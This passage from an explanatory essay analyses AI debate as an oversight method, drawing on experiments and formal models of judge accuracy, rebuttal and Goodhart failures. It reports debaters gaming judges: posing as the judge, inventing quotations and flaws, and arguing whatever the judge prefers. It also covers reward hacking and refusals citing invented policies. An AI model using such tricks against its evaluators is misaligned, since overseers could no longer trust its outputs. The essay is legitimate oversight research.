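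The defence depends on somebody knowing what to check. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested judges who had to work this out for themselves. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants rated the two possible answers, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Participants knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate.

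Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller in those cases, so checking did provide some information. But many participants treated an answer as confirmed if they found nothing that clearly contradicted it, and the suggestions did not help. Participants were right 73% of the time with suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. When experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

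The noisy-convincingness model shows why trust in the AI is hard to give up. If the AI is right three times out of four, the judge should give its answer a head start of ln 3, or about 1.1. With this head start and d equal to 1, the judge picks the true answer 89% of the time when the AI is right but only 48% of the time when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is 79%, against 73% for a judge who ignores the AI's record. The head start improves average accuracy but makes the judge worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and catching them is the purpose of supervision.

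No opponent pointed out the weak point to these participants. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants one AI-written argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. Debates with several turns might improve accuracy, but neither experiment tested them.

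### Keeping the story consistent

A true account also tends to stay consistent without effort, whereas someone defending a false one may have to invent a new explanation for every question. Someone who claims nobody ever built a working supersonic airliner has to explain the Concorde crash in 2000, perhaps as an accident during a test flight, and then explain who the passengers were.

Kovařík and Carey think this is critical to debate's success, although their feature debates do not include it. They imagine a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, in which the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further claims, until one contradicts an earlier statement or is specific enough for the judge to check by inspecting a pixel.

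The size of this advantage depends on the liar's skill. If each question has a 10% chance of exposing a contradiction, ten questions will expose at least one 65% of the time. If a more careful liar lowers that chance to 2%, ten questions will expose one only 18% of the time. Training could therefore weaken an advantage that looked strong at the start by making the liar more careful.

Whether the false side is easier to argue also depends on who asks the questions. In the consultancy version of the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges questioned the consultant for three rounds, and their accuracy did not improve. The consultant had to keep its story consistent, but the judges did not know enough to ask the questions that would have exposed it. An opponent with the same knowledge as the consultant should be much better at asking such questions.

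### Arguing for what the model believes

Models may also be more persuasive when they believe what they are saying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked four models for their opinions several times and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when arguing for their own opinions.

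If a model's opinions are mostly true, the truth has an advantage. But a model that sincerely believes something false would have the same advantage in defending it. The experiment also could not measure judge accuracy, because the questions had no agreed answers.

A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers used another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments that the same debater made for and against its own opinion. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's opinion as clearer and more relevant, and found they usually cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

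The judge's own opinions could also explain both results. Depending on the protocol, the judge picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were debating. If the judge's opinions resembled the debaters', a debater defending its own opinion would usually have been arguing for the side the judge already favored, and could have won more often even with worse arguments. That advantage would disappear with a judge that held different views.

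The models also readily gave up their opinions to win. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's opinion and let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but did so much less without this description. A debater that can choose its answer may therefore learn to argue for the answer the judge prefers, even if it argues better for the answer it believes.

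When the debaters took turns, the judge also significantly favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. In feature debates, a large advantage for the last speaker means the judge's final belief may be far from the truth, because the worst possible error is at least half the difference between the beliefs the two speaking orders produce. With a real judge, the same pattern may only be a side bias. If the debaters write simultaneously, swapping their order can average out such a bias, but it cannot help the judge when the honest side needs more time to answer.

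## When an opponent can expose a false argument

A debater can attack what the other side has said as well as make its own case. The formula σ(d + skill gap + side bias) leaves this out, because each argument's score stays the same whatever the opponent replies. To include it, let a rebuttal lower the score of a flawed argument by r and the score of a sound argument by r′. The argument for the false answer is flawed, so it loses r. The argument for the true answer loses r′, because the opponent can still invent an objection and the judge may believe it. Between equally skilled debaters, the true side's lead becomes

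(true score − r′) − (false score − r) = d + r − r′

Rebuttal therefore helps the judge only if real flaws cost an argument more than invented ones do.

Suppose the false answer in a debate about a story starts out more plausible, with d = −0.5, so the judge is right 38% of the time. The honest debater then quotes the next line of the story, which changes the meaning of its opponent's best quotation and lowers the false side's convincingness by 2. The opponent can only complain vaguely, which lowers the true side's convincingness by 0.5. The true side now leads by 1, and the judge's accuracy rises to 73%.

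The opposite can happen in a debate about a technical proof. Suppose d starts at 1, but the real flaw takes a page to explain, so pointing it out lowers the false side's convincingness by only 0.5. The dishonest debater confidently claims that the honest proof ignores a well-known counterexample. No such counterexample exists, but the judge cannot tell, and the claim lowers the true side's convincingness by 2. As a result, d falls to −0.5 and accuracy drops from 73% to 38%.

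Training can raise both r and r′, since a critic rewarded according to the verdict earns as much for inventing a flaw that the judge believes as for finding a real one. If the two grow by the same amount, the judge gains nothing.

### Which arguments become worth making

When both debaters are equally persuasive, their skill cancels out of the verdict and doesn't change which arguments they have reason to make, but rebuttal can. In the earlier example, the debater on the false side won 73% of the time with a misleading quotation that scored 2 and 27% with an honest case that scored 0, against a true argument that scored 1. If the opponent can expose the quotation, lowering its score by 3, and finds nothing to expose in the honest case, the quotation wins only 12% of the time. The debater then does better with the honest case, and switching to it raises the judge's accuracy from 27% to 73%.

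This works only if the opponent usually catches the quotation. If the opponent catches it half the time, the debater who uses it still wins about 43% of debates, well above the 27% for the honest case, so training would continue to reward the quotation. The honest case becomes the better choice only when the opponent catches the quotation about three times in four.

Rebuttal can also work when the two roles are unequal. Suppose the lone advocate with skill 1 from earlier becomes a proposer who faces a critic. Without the critic, at d = 1, the judge accepted 82% of the advocate's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, and was right 60% of the time. If the critic's objections lower the convincingness of right answers by 0.5 and of wrong answers by 2, the acceptance rates fall to 73% and 18%, and accuracy rises to 77%. The critic doesn't have to be as persuasive as the proposer, as long as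 its objections weaken wrong answers more than right ones. These calculations extend the model and are not published results.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested this unequal kind of debate. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and another copy, acting as critic, decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem but not the correct answer.

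The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing right solutions with one for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The scores below come from a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), except for the last column. That column comes from the original paper and gives the share of correct verdicts after a full debate in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

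| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | First critique only | Full debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 53% |

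Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the first three, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it read only the solution, but in the other two it was no better. In those two, the judge also did less of its own checking after hearing a critic. The gpt-oss judge, for example, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% after a debate.

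Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better-informed critic and a judge who checks the critic's claims, though they treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The conclusion is plausible, but both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one condition alone would be enough.

Two of their transcripts show how much depends on the judge. In one problem, a program had to decide whether a tree with a given number of nodes could have subtrees whose sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes the smallest possible total is 5, but the program also accepted 3 and 4. When the judge had only the solution, it reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried an input that neither debater had run and found the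 error.

In the other problem, the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program had a special case for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Here r was close to zero because the judge did not check the critic's claim.

Critics also invented flaws. One skipped a step while tracing a correct program, said the output was wrong, and repeated the claim after the proposer pointed out the missing step. Correct solutions that critics wrongly rejected made up 3% to 11% of all solutions on code but less than 2% on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible than a false rule that several example grids would contradict.

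The published error rates allow a rough estimate of r and r′ for the critic's first message. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 64% of wrong programs when it saw only the program and 30% after the critic spoke, so r was about 1.4. Its acceptance of right programs rose slightly, from 94% to 95%, so r′ was about −0.3 and the net gain was about 1.8. For gpt-oss, r and r′ were both about −0.2, so the effects cancelled.

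A negative r′ is possible here because the critic can agree, and its agreement makes a right answer more convincing. Almost all of the Opus judge's improvement came from such endorsements. Its acceptance rate for right solutions rose from 65% to 99%, though it also accepted slightly more wrong ones. A critic that always had to object could not help in this way, so the results may not carry over to debates with assigned sides. A commenter told Elasky and colleagues that their setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not like adversarial debate.

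The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favors debate because it penalizes judges who accept most answers. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

The comparison with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate in other ways. When Elasky and colleagues removed the Qwen judge's instructions to distrust the proposer and look for failures, consultancy improved, and debate's advantage on code fell from 14 points to 7. When they kept the instructions but replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic, the advantage fell to 3 points. On mathematics problems, which they added in the post, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 after a debate and 0.68 after consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it read only the solution, so debate avoided the harm from consultancy without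 improving the judge's score.

The table's evidence that the successful judges checked the critic's claims is also weaker than it looks. The checking rates come from a single AI reviewer, and no human has verified a sample of its labels. The post reports that the Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it correctly identified, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably erred on harder problems, which would lower recall even if the judge did check the claims. But the researchers suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's verdict, which works only as long as the critic is honest.

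Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique seems to account for almost all of r when the models are not being trained. Later rounds could still matter in training, for instance by penalizing critics who invent objections, but the experiment did not test this.

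### When a little checking makes things worse

Giving a judge a way to check claims lowered its accuracy in a 2026 experiment with debates about fictional worlds. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated 106 questions about invented countries, with one copy defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The debaters had a page-long description of each world. The judge saw only the transcript, but it could query another model, which had the description, about whether the text supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, over 318 debates for each number of queries.

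| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With two questions, the larger judge's log-odds of being right fell from about 3.9 to 2.3, and the smaller judge's from 1.5 to 1.0. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, though this test covered only 39 debates.

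Most of the larger judge's new mistakes followed a wrong or misleading check of the honest debater's claims. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but not whether it was disputed, and the checking model answered no instead of reporting that the text did not address the point. The honest debater lost credibility over a detail, which corresponds to an increase in r′ in the rebuttal model. The smaller judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, got a yes, and took this as support for the wrong answer.

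The larger judge knew nothing about these worlds but was right 98% of the time with no questions, so the false answers cannot have been very convincing. Checks might have helped more against better liars. The experiment does show that a judge needs to know which claims matter, and that an unreliable check can hurt the honest side more than the dishonest one.

### Talk that costs nothing

A more fundamental objection is that competition may give debaters no reason to tell the judge anything useful. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) consider a yes-or-no question with two debaters on opposite sides. Each debater cares only about winning and can send any message without penalty. The judge is perfectly rational and sees each debater's initial answer and reasoning before the debate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in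 the worst Nash equilibrium, the judge makes as many errors after the debate as it would without it.

Whatever rule the judge uses to turn a transcript into a verdict, each debater looks for the message most likely to win under it. Neither the debater's goal nor the messages available to it depend on which answer is true, so it can send the same message in either case. The transcript then contains no information about the truth. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, a concept from the theory of "cheap talk" that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982.

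Chen and colleagues accept that a debate may reach a better equilibrium, and they describe their result as compatible with the informative debates of Khan and colleagues. Their assumptions seem to support a stronger conclusion, at least when both debaters know the truth. The debaters then play the same zero-sum game whichever answer is true, and a player's chance of winning a zero-sum game is the same in all its equilibria. The verdict is therefore unrelated to the truth in *every* equilibrium, beyond what the judge already knew. This extension of their argument is not a published result. If it is right, a debate can inform the judge only if it breaks one of the assumptions.

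The easiest assumption to question is that any debater can send any message. Debaters quote documents and cite steps that a judge can check, and a liar cannot produce a genuine quotation of text that does not exist. In the rebuttal model, r = r′ under this assumption, because a debater can make every objection to a flawed argument just as convincingly against a sound one. If the judge can check the objections, r and r′ could differ.

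In the debate about the travelling family, both sides quoted real lines from the story, so a program that looked for the exact words would have approved both. Such a program stops a liar from making up a quotation but not from choosing a misleading one. The check helps the judge decide who is right only if the true side is more likely to pass it.

Suppose a check upholds a real objection with probability a and an invented one with probability b. An upheld objection should then raise a rational judge's log-odds that the argument is flawed by ln(a/b). If the check upholds 90% of real objections and 30% of invented ones, an upheld objection triples the odds of a flaw. If it upholds 90% of both, the judge learns nothing, and the debaters are back to making claims the judge can't verify. The checking model in the fictional worlds sometimes sided with the wrong debater, which brings a and b closer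 together. Even a perfect check helps only if the opponent can find the flaw, which may be impossible in a long argument.

The reply therefore succeeds when the judge can check claims reliably and the truth limits which claims pass the check. Quotations do not automatically meet these conditions.

Chen and colleagues also had models look for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. They scored the results with F2, which weights catching mistakes more heavily than avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o mini as judge, competitive debate scored 62 out of 100, while GPT-4o mini working alone scored 81. The theorem does not predict this drop, because a rational judge could have ignored the debate and done no worse than it did alone. A better explanation is that the judge believed overconfident claims and misreadings of the task, both of which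 the researchers found in the transcripts.

Their alternative protocol scored 84. It asks each debater to supply what the other has missed instead of trying to win, and it checks quotations against the source text. Because it both changes the debaters' instructions and adds the checks, the comparison cannot show how much the checks contributed. The models were also following prompts, and a developer who trained them to win could not rely on an instruction to cooperate.

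### Rules that favor the side with more evidence

If the truth limits what each side can say, the judge can choose a rule that uses this. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. The politician asks two economists with opposite biases for four supporting examples each, which the politician will verify. One side has 32 examples available and the other has only 8. Both can supply four, so the politician learns nothing from receiving them.

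The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit, and so is more likely to win.

In one version, the politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random, separately for each economist, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, while the economist with 8 can form only 70. The side with less evidence therefore holds the highest-ranked set with probability 70 / (35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%. If each economist submitted a single example, that probability would be 8 / 40, or 20%.

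Like argument-level errors when d = 0, the random ranking favors whichever side searched more arguments. Heckett and Conitzer use that effect to measure how many verified arguments each side has.

The politician can do better if the economists know each other's examples. The politician marks a random 0.45% of the sets as preferred and picks a random winner for each possible pair of preferred sets. The side with 32 examples will have about 160 preferred sets, while the other will usually have none. If the other side does have one or two, the stronger side can almost certainly find a set that beats them. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the side with more evidence at least 99.99% of the time. In general, no rule can make the error fall this quickly when the debaters cannot see each other's options.

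Chen and colleagues' result does not apply here because the economists cannot submit examples that do not exist. The judge must also be able to commit to a strange rule and follow it, even when the losing examples look more impressive. Writing out the rule for the politician would take a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. Even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for it.

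The rules also measure how much evidence each side has available, which helps only if the true side has more. In an AI debate, whether it does depends on how well the judge can verify what the debaters submit. If fabricated examples pass the check, the false side may have 32 examples and the true side 8, and the same rule will choose the false answer 99.99% of the time.

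## Sorting the Goodhart failures that debate can and cannot remove

Fabricating evidence is only one way a debater can win while being wrong. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four types of Goodhart failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Debate has two defences against them, rebuttal and symmetry, where symmetry means that both debaters are equally skilled and search equally hard. The types often occur together, but it helps to consider them separately because rebuttal and symmetry work against different ones.

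### Arguments that look better than they are

Regressional failure occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

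In the judge model, the noise is the judge's error in scoring each argument. Suppose that, across arguments for one answer, merit and the judge's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 arguments then scores about 2.5 above the average, but only half of that is merit, so the judge overrates the argument by about 1.25.

A judge who hears a lone advocate has to correct for regressional failure, which *Embedded Agency* calls the easiest type of Goodhart failure to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example, the judge should halve the distance between each score and the average. A debate judge can skip this step, since halving both distances doesn't change which score is higher. If both debaters submit their best of 16, the judge overrates both by 1.25 on average, so the comparison is fair.

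In about 19% of such debates, chance still leads the judge to overrate the false side's argument by at least 1 more than the true side's, which is enough to cancel a truth advantage of 1. Without any selection the figure is 24%, so the search helps a little.

The comparison is also unfair if the judge's errors are larger for one kind of argument. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for arguments from quotations and 2 for arguments from statistics. By Bayes' rule, the judge should then count half of a quotation argument's score but only a fifth of a statistical argument's. A statistical argument that scores 4 above average is worth 0.8, and a quotation argument that scores 2 above average is worth 1, but a judge who compares raw scores picks the statistical argument. A rebuttal could help, because the opponent gains by showing the judge where it has overrated an argument.

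*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition including it is very broad. In the judge model's example with equal errors, harder selection never makes the chosen argument worse, which partly supports this objection.

### Arguments unlike those the judge knows

In extremal failure, optimization pushes into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it used to. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Someone who had learned in ordinary weather how the gauge's readings relate to damage would underestimate a storm's damage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where strong optimization leads to outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training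 data and whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

A measured value of d, the true side's lead in convincingness score, only applies to arguments like those in the measurement. Suppose a developer finds that d is 1 for arguments of ten steps, and training then teaches both debaters to write a hundred steps. If the extra length adds 2 to both scores, d is still 1 and the judge is right 73% of the time. If it adds 2 to true arguments and 4 to false ones, because length hides flaws, the true side trails by 1 and accuracy falls to 27%.

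In a third case, the judge can no longer follow either argument, and its scores are unrelated to the truth. Its accuracy is then 50%, even though both sides have degraded in exactly the same way, because symmetry can cancel inflated scores but can't help the judge understand the arguments.

Rebuttal might restore the judge's accuracy. If the opponent points out a flaw in step 63, the judge only has to assess that step, which may be as simple as anything in the original ten-step arguments. This works only if the opponent finds the step and the judge can follow the rebuttal. Training also optimizes rebuttals, so they may become as unfamiliar as the arguments they answer. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change in behavior is sharp. A developer who has tested the judge only on ordinary arguments would get no warning of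 this change.

### Signs of correctness without correctness

Causal failure occurs when someone raises the measure by some means other than achieving the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Gao and colleagues apply the idea to answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by that model's score then produces longer answers that are no better.

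*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small example in which a legal reasoning model, trained on a reward for surface features, wrote more citations and jargon and stopped committing to answers. On 84 held-out examples, the reward rose but correctness did not. The paper proves that refusing to commit is the best policy under any reward of this kind that doesn't penalize abstaining. A debater with an assigned side can't refuse to commit, but it can still add citations.

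Suppose that before training, 80% of true arguments and 40% of false ones contain a precise citation, that a citation adds 1 to an argument's score, and that everything else gives the true side a lead of 1. The judge is right 78% of the time. If only the false side learns to cite something every time, accuracy falls to 68%. If both sides learn to, accuracy is 73%. Training both sides removes the false side's unfair gain, but accuracy is still five percentage points lower than before training because citations no longer help the judge tell true arguments from false ones.

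Rebuttal can make the judge more accurate than it was before training. Suppose the true side's citations are genuine and the false side's are empty, and the opponent exposes an empty citation 75% of the time, which removes the point it earned. Accuracy then rises to 84%, because a citation that survives an opponent's scrutiny is a better sign of truth than a citation alone. But if the judge believes attacks on genuine citations just as often, accuracy is 72%, slightly worse than with no rebuttals. All the figures in these examples come from the model, not from an experiment.

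Judges differ in which cues sway them. In one test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a length cue changed 16 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but at most 3 for five language-model judges from 2026. An authority cue still changed between 9 and 32 of the newer judges' verdicts, and between 26 and 35 when it was on the better answer. A judge that already preferred the better answer could only change its verdict by turning against that answer, so some judges may have started to distrust authority cues. Such distrust would protect them from empty citations, but it would also penalize a debater for citing a real source.

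### Debaters that aim at the judge

In adversarial failure, an agent with its own goals causes the breakdown. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Debate training resembles this scheme, since the debaters aim for favorable verdicts only because the developer rewards them for it.

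*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers this category too broad to be very useful. It overlaps with the others, since a debater can exploit a judge with empty citations or arguments too long to follow. Unlike the others, though, it involves a debater who searches for weaknesses, which makes forecasting harder because the ones that matter may never have appeared in earlier arguments. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

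In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, when Alice trained without an opponent, she began to insert commentary posing as the judge or as the critic, Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Bob took part in training, Alice's late solutions did not show these tricks.

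Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions by the same model, with no rebuttal of either. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one solution. This suggests that Bob's criticism, rather than the symmetry of showing two solutions, made the judge harder to exploit, although the researchers don't claim to understand the mechanism.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. A limit of 150 words or fewer fixed this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Only the critic writes critiques, so the judge's bias toward long or confident ones favors that role, even when both roles share the same weights.

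Suppose exploiting a weakness in the judge adds 3 to a debater's convincingness, and the true side's advantage, d, is 1. If both debaters can exploit the weakness, the boosts cancel and the judge's accuracy is 73%. If only the false side can, because it involves inventing evidence, accuracy is 12%. An opponent who could explain the trick to the judge would have to succeed 62% of the time to raise accuracy to 50%.

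*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploited AI judges that had no special training on simple mathematics problems. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, with no trick for a critic to explain. A filter for manipulative language would miss them, but a critic who can do the arithmetic could point to the wrong line, so this may be one of the easier cases for debate.

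### Sorting failures by how much harm they do

Since 2024, several papers have classified Goodhart failures by their outcome instead of their cause. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls a failure weak if optimizing the measure further is useless and strong if it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens among options scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises.

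| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

In a debate, the goal is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is accuracy. The earlier best-of-n results can therefore be classified by what happens to accuracy. With normal errors of equal spread, accuracy approaches 100%, so any failure is benign at worst. With Gumbel errors, it levels off at 73%, which is a weak failure. If the scores of false arguments are normal but more spread out than those of true ones, accuracy approaches 0%, which is a strong failure. Power-law errors bring accuracy back to 50%. That is a weak failure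 by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong because accuracy peaks and further selection then lowers it.

Equal search by both debaters doesn't change a judge's class, because without fresh noise the same argument still wins. Rebuttal could change the class, because it can lower the scores of the most overrated arguments.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes one reassuring result from this work, that optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. This result doesn't help with debate judges, because an answer can't be better than correct and so the goal has no tail. Whether optimization stays useful in debate therefore depends on the judge's errors.

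For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb that if the score has a correlation of ρ with the goal, it is safe to select no less than about the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates. This limit is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Choosing the best of 16 arguments selects roughly the top 6%, which would require a correlation of about 0.998. The rule assumes heavy tails, so it is probably far too strict for many judges, but it shows that a high correlation on ordinary arguments guarantees little under strong selection.

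These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption the damage can be unlimited, because selection drifts towards the options with the largest errors, which may be the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to fall on bad options and a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. Doubling the threshold score divides the average goal by 8 when the tail parameter is 4, and by 32 when it is 6, which gives a lighter tail. The same could happen with a debate judge if its largest errors are about false arguments, as they might be when liars can invent evidence. This is another reason to measure true and false arguments separately.

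A further definition compares the end of training with the beginning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes it from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. A reward that correlates with the true goal on a reference model's outputs is hackable if the model that maximizes it does worse on the true goal than the reference model. Suppose Alice starts at 60% accuracy, reaches 75% and ends at 70%. By this definition no hacking has occurred, since 70% is better than 60%, but a developer deciding when to stop training would still care about the five-point drop from 75%.

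### Whether a judge can always learn what is wrong

Debate is most likely to remove extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures when an opponent can explain them. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues for debate on the assumption that such an explanation always exists.

The assumption comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worried about optimizing human judgments. Even with a perfect model of how a person judges options, the option the person rates highest may be terrible, because people misjudge things. Armstrong's "No Indescribable Hellworld" hypothesis is that it would always be possible to explain to the person why a terrible option is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. Anyone with a reliable source of defeaters could optimize human judgments fairly safely.

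Training an AI to produce defeaters isn't a reliable way to get good ones, because the AI will learn to produce convincing objections to everything. Demski therefore adds a second assumption, that bad defeaters have defeaters too. Two debaters can then keep each other honest, since each can answer the other's false objections with true ones.

He also proposes an unusual way to score the debate, in which the judge evaluates each message as it arrives. A debater earns 1 point for a message that seems to defeat the previous one, loses 2 when the opponent's reply seems to defeat its message, and can concede at any time. In his example, someone has found $100. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious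 for donuts. The second then concedes, and both finish with −1.

The larger penalty is meant to stop a debater that has lost points from lying to win them back. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each message, and the opponent always exposes a lie if it gets to reply. With a penalty of 1, a debater that lies gains 1 point and then loses it 90% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1 points. With a penalty of 2, it loses 0.8 points on average.

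The same penalty can deter an honest debater from exposing a lie. Doing so earns 1 point but risks 2, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent has less than a 50% chance of answering with another convincing lie. Otherwise the honest debater does better to concede, and the original lie stands. Demski acknowledges that this is a high bar.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic problem in the comments. If every argument has a convincing objection, even an honest one, then nothing in the game separates honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski largely agreed, and conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to a zero-sum game. He still hoped that true objections are easier to find during training, even if a clever enough opponent could find a convincing objection to anything.

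He made the original assumption mainly because it is hard to see what violating our values could mean if nobody could ever explain the violation to us. This argument is reasonable for values but much weaker for facts. Whether a large number is prime doesn't depend on whether anyone can show it, and a judge who accepts a false proof may never find out.

Even a short explanation can be impossible to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the prime-number example of such an argument, the defeater is a divisor that any judge could check but neither debater can find. The false argument therefore wins even though Demski's assumption holds.

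The judge also has to accept the explanation. Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge kept rewarding refusals that cited an invented policy, even after the researchers warned it about the trick in its instructions. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward Bob for convincing their judge of the truth, but he improved only slowly. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was persuading the judge, which the researchers suspect was stubborn or noisy.

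These difficulties multiply. If the opponent finds the flaw 80% of the time and the judge accepts 70% of correct explanations, the opponent defeats only 56% of bad arguments. In the earlier example of the misleading quotation, the opponent had to catch it about three times in four before the honest case became the better choice. Most bad arguments plausibly have some explanation of what is wrong with them, but debate also needs the opponent to find that explanation, fit it into the debate, and get the judge to believe it more readily than a false objection to a good argument.

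| Failure type | What symmetry does | What rebuttal does | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Cancels the average overrating if both sides search equally and the judge's errors are equally large | Can correct the judge's view of an overrated argument | Chance differences between the two errors |
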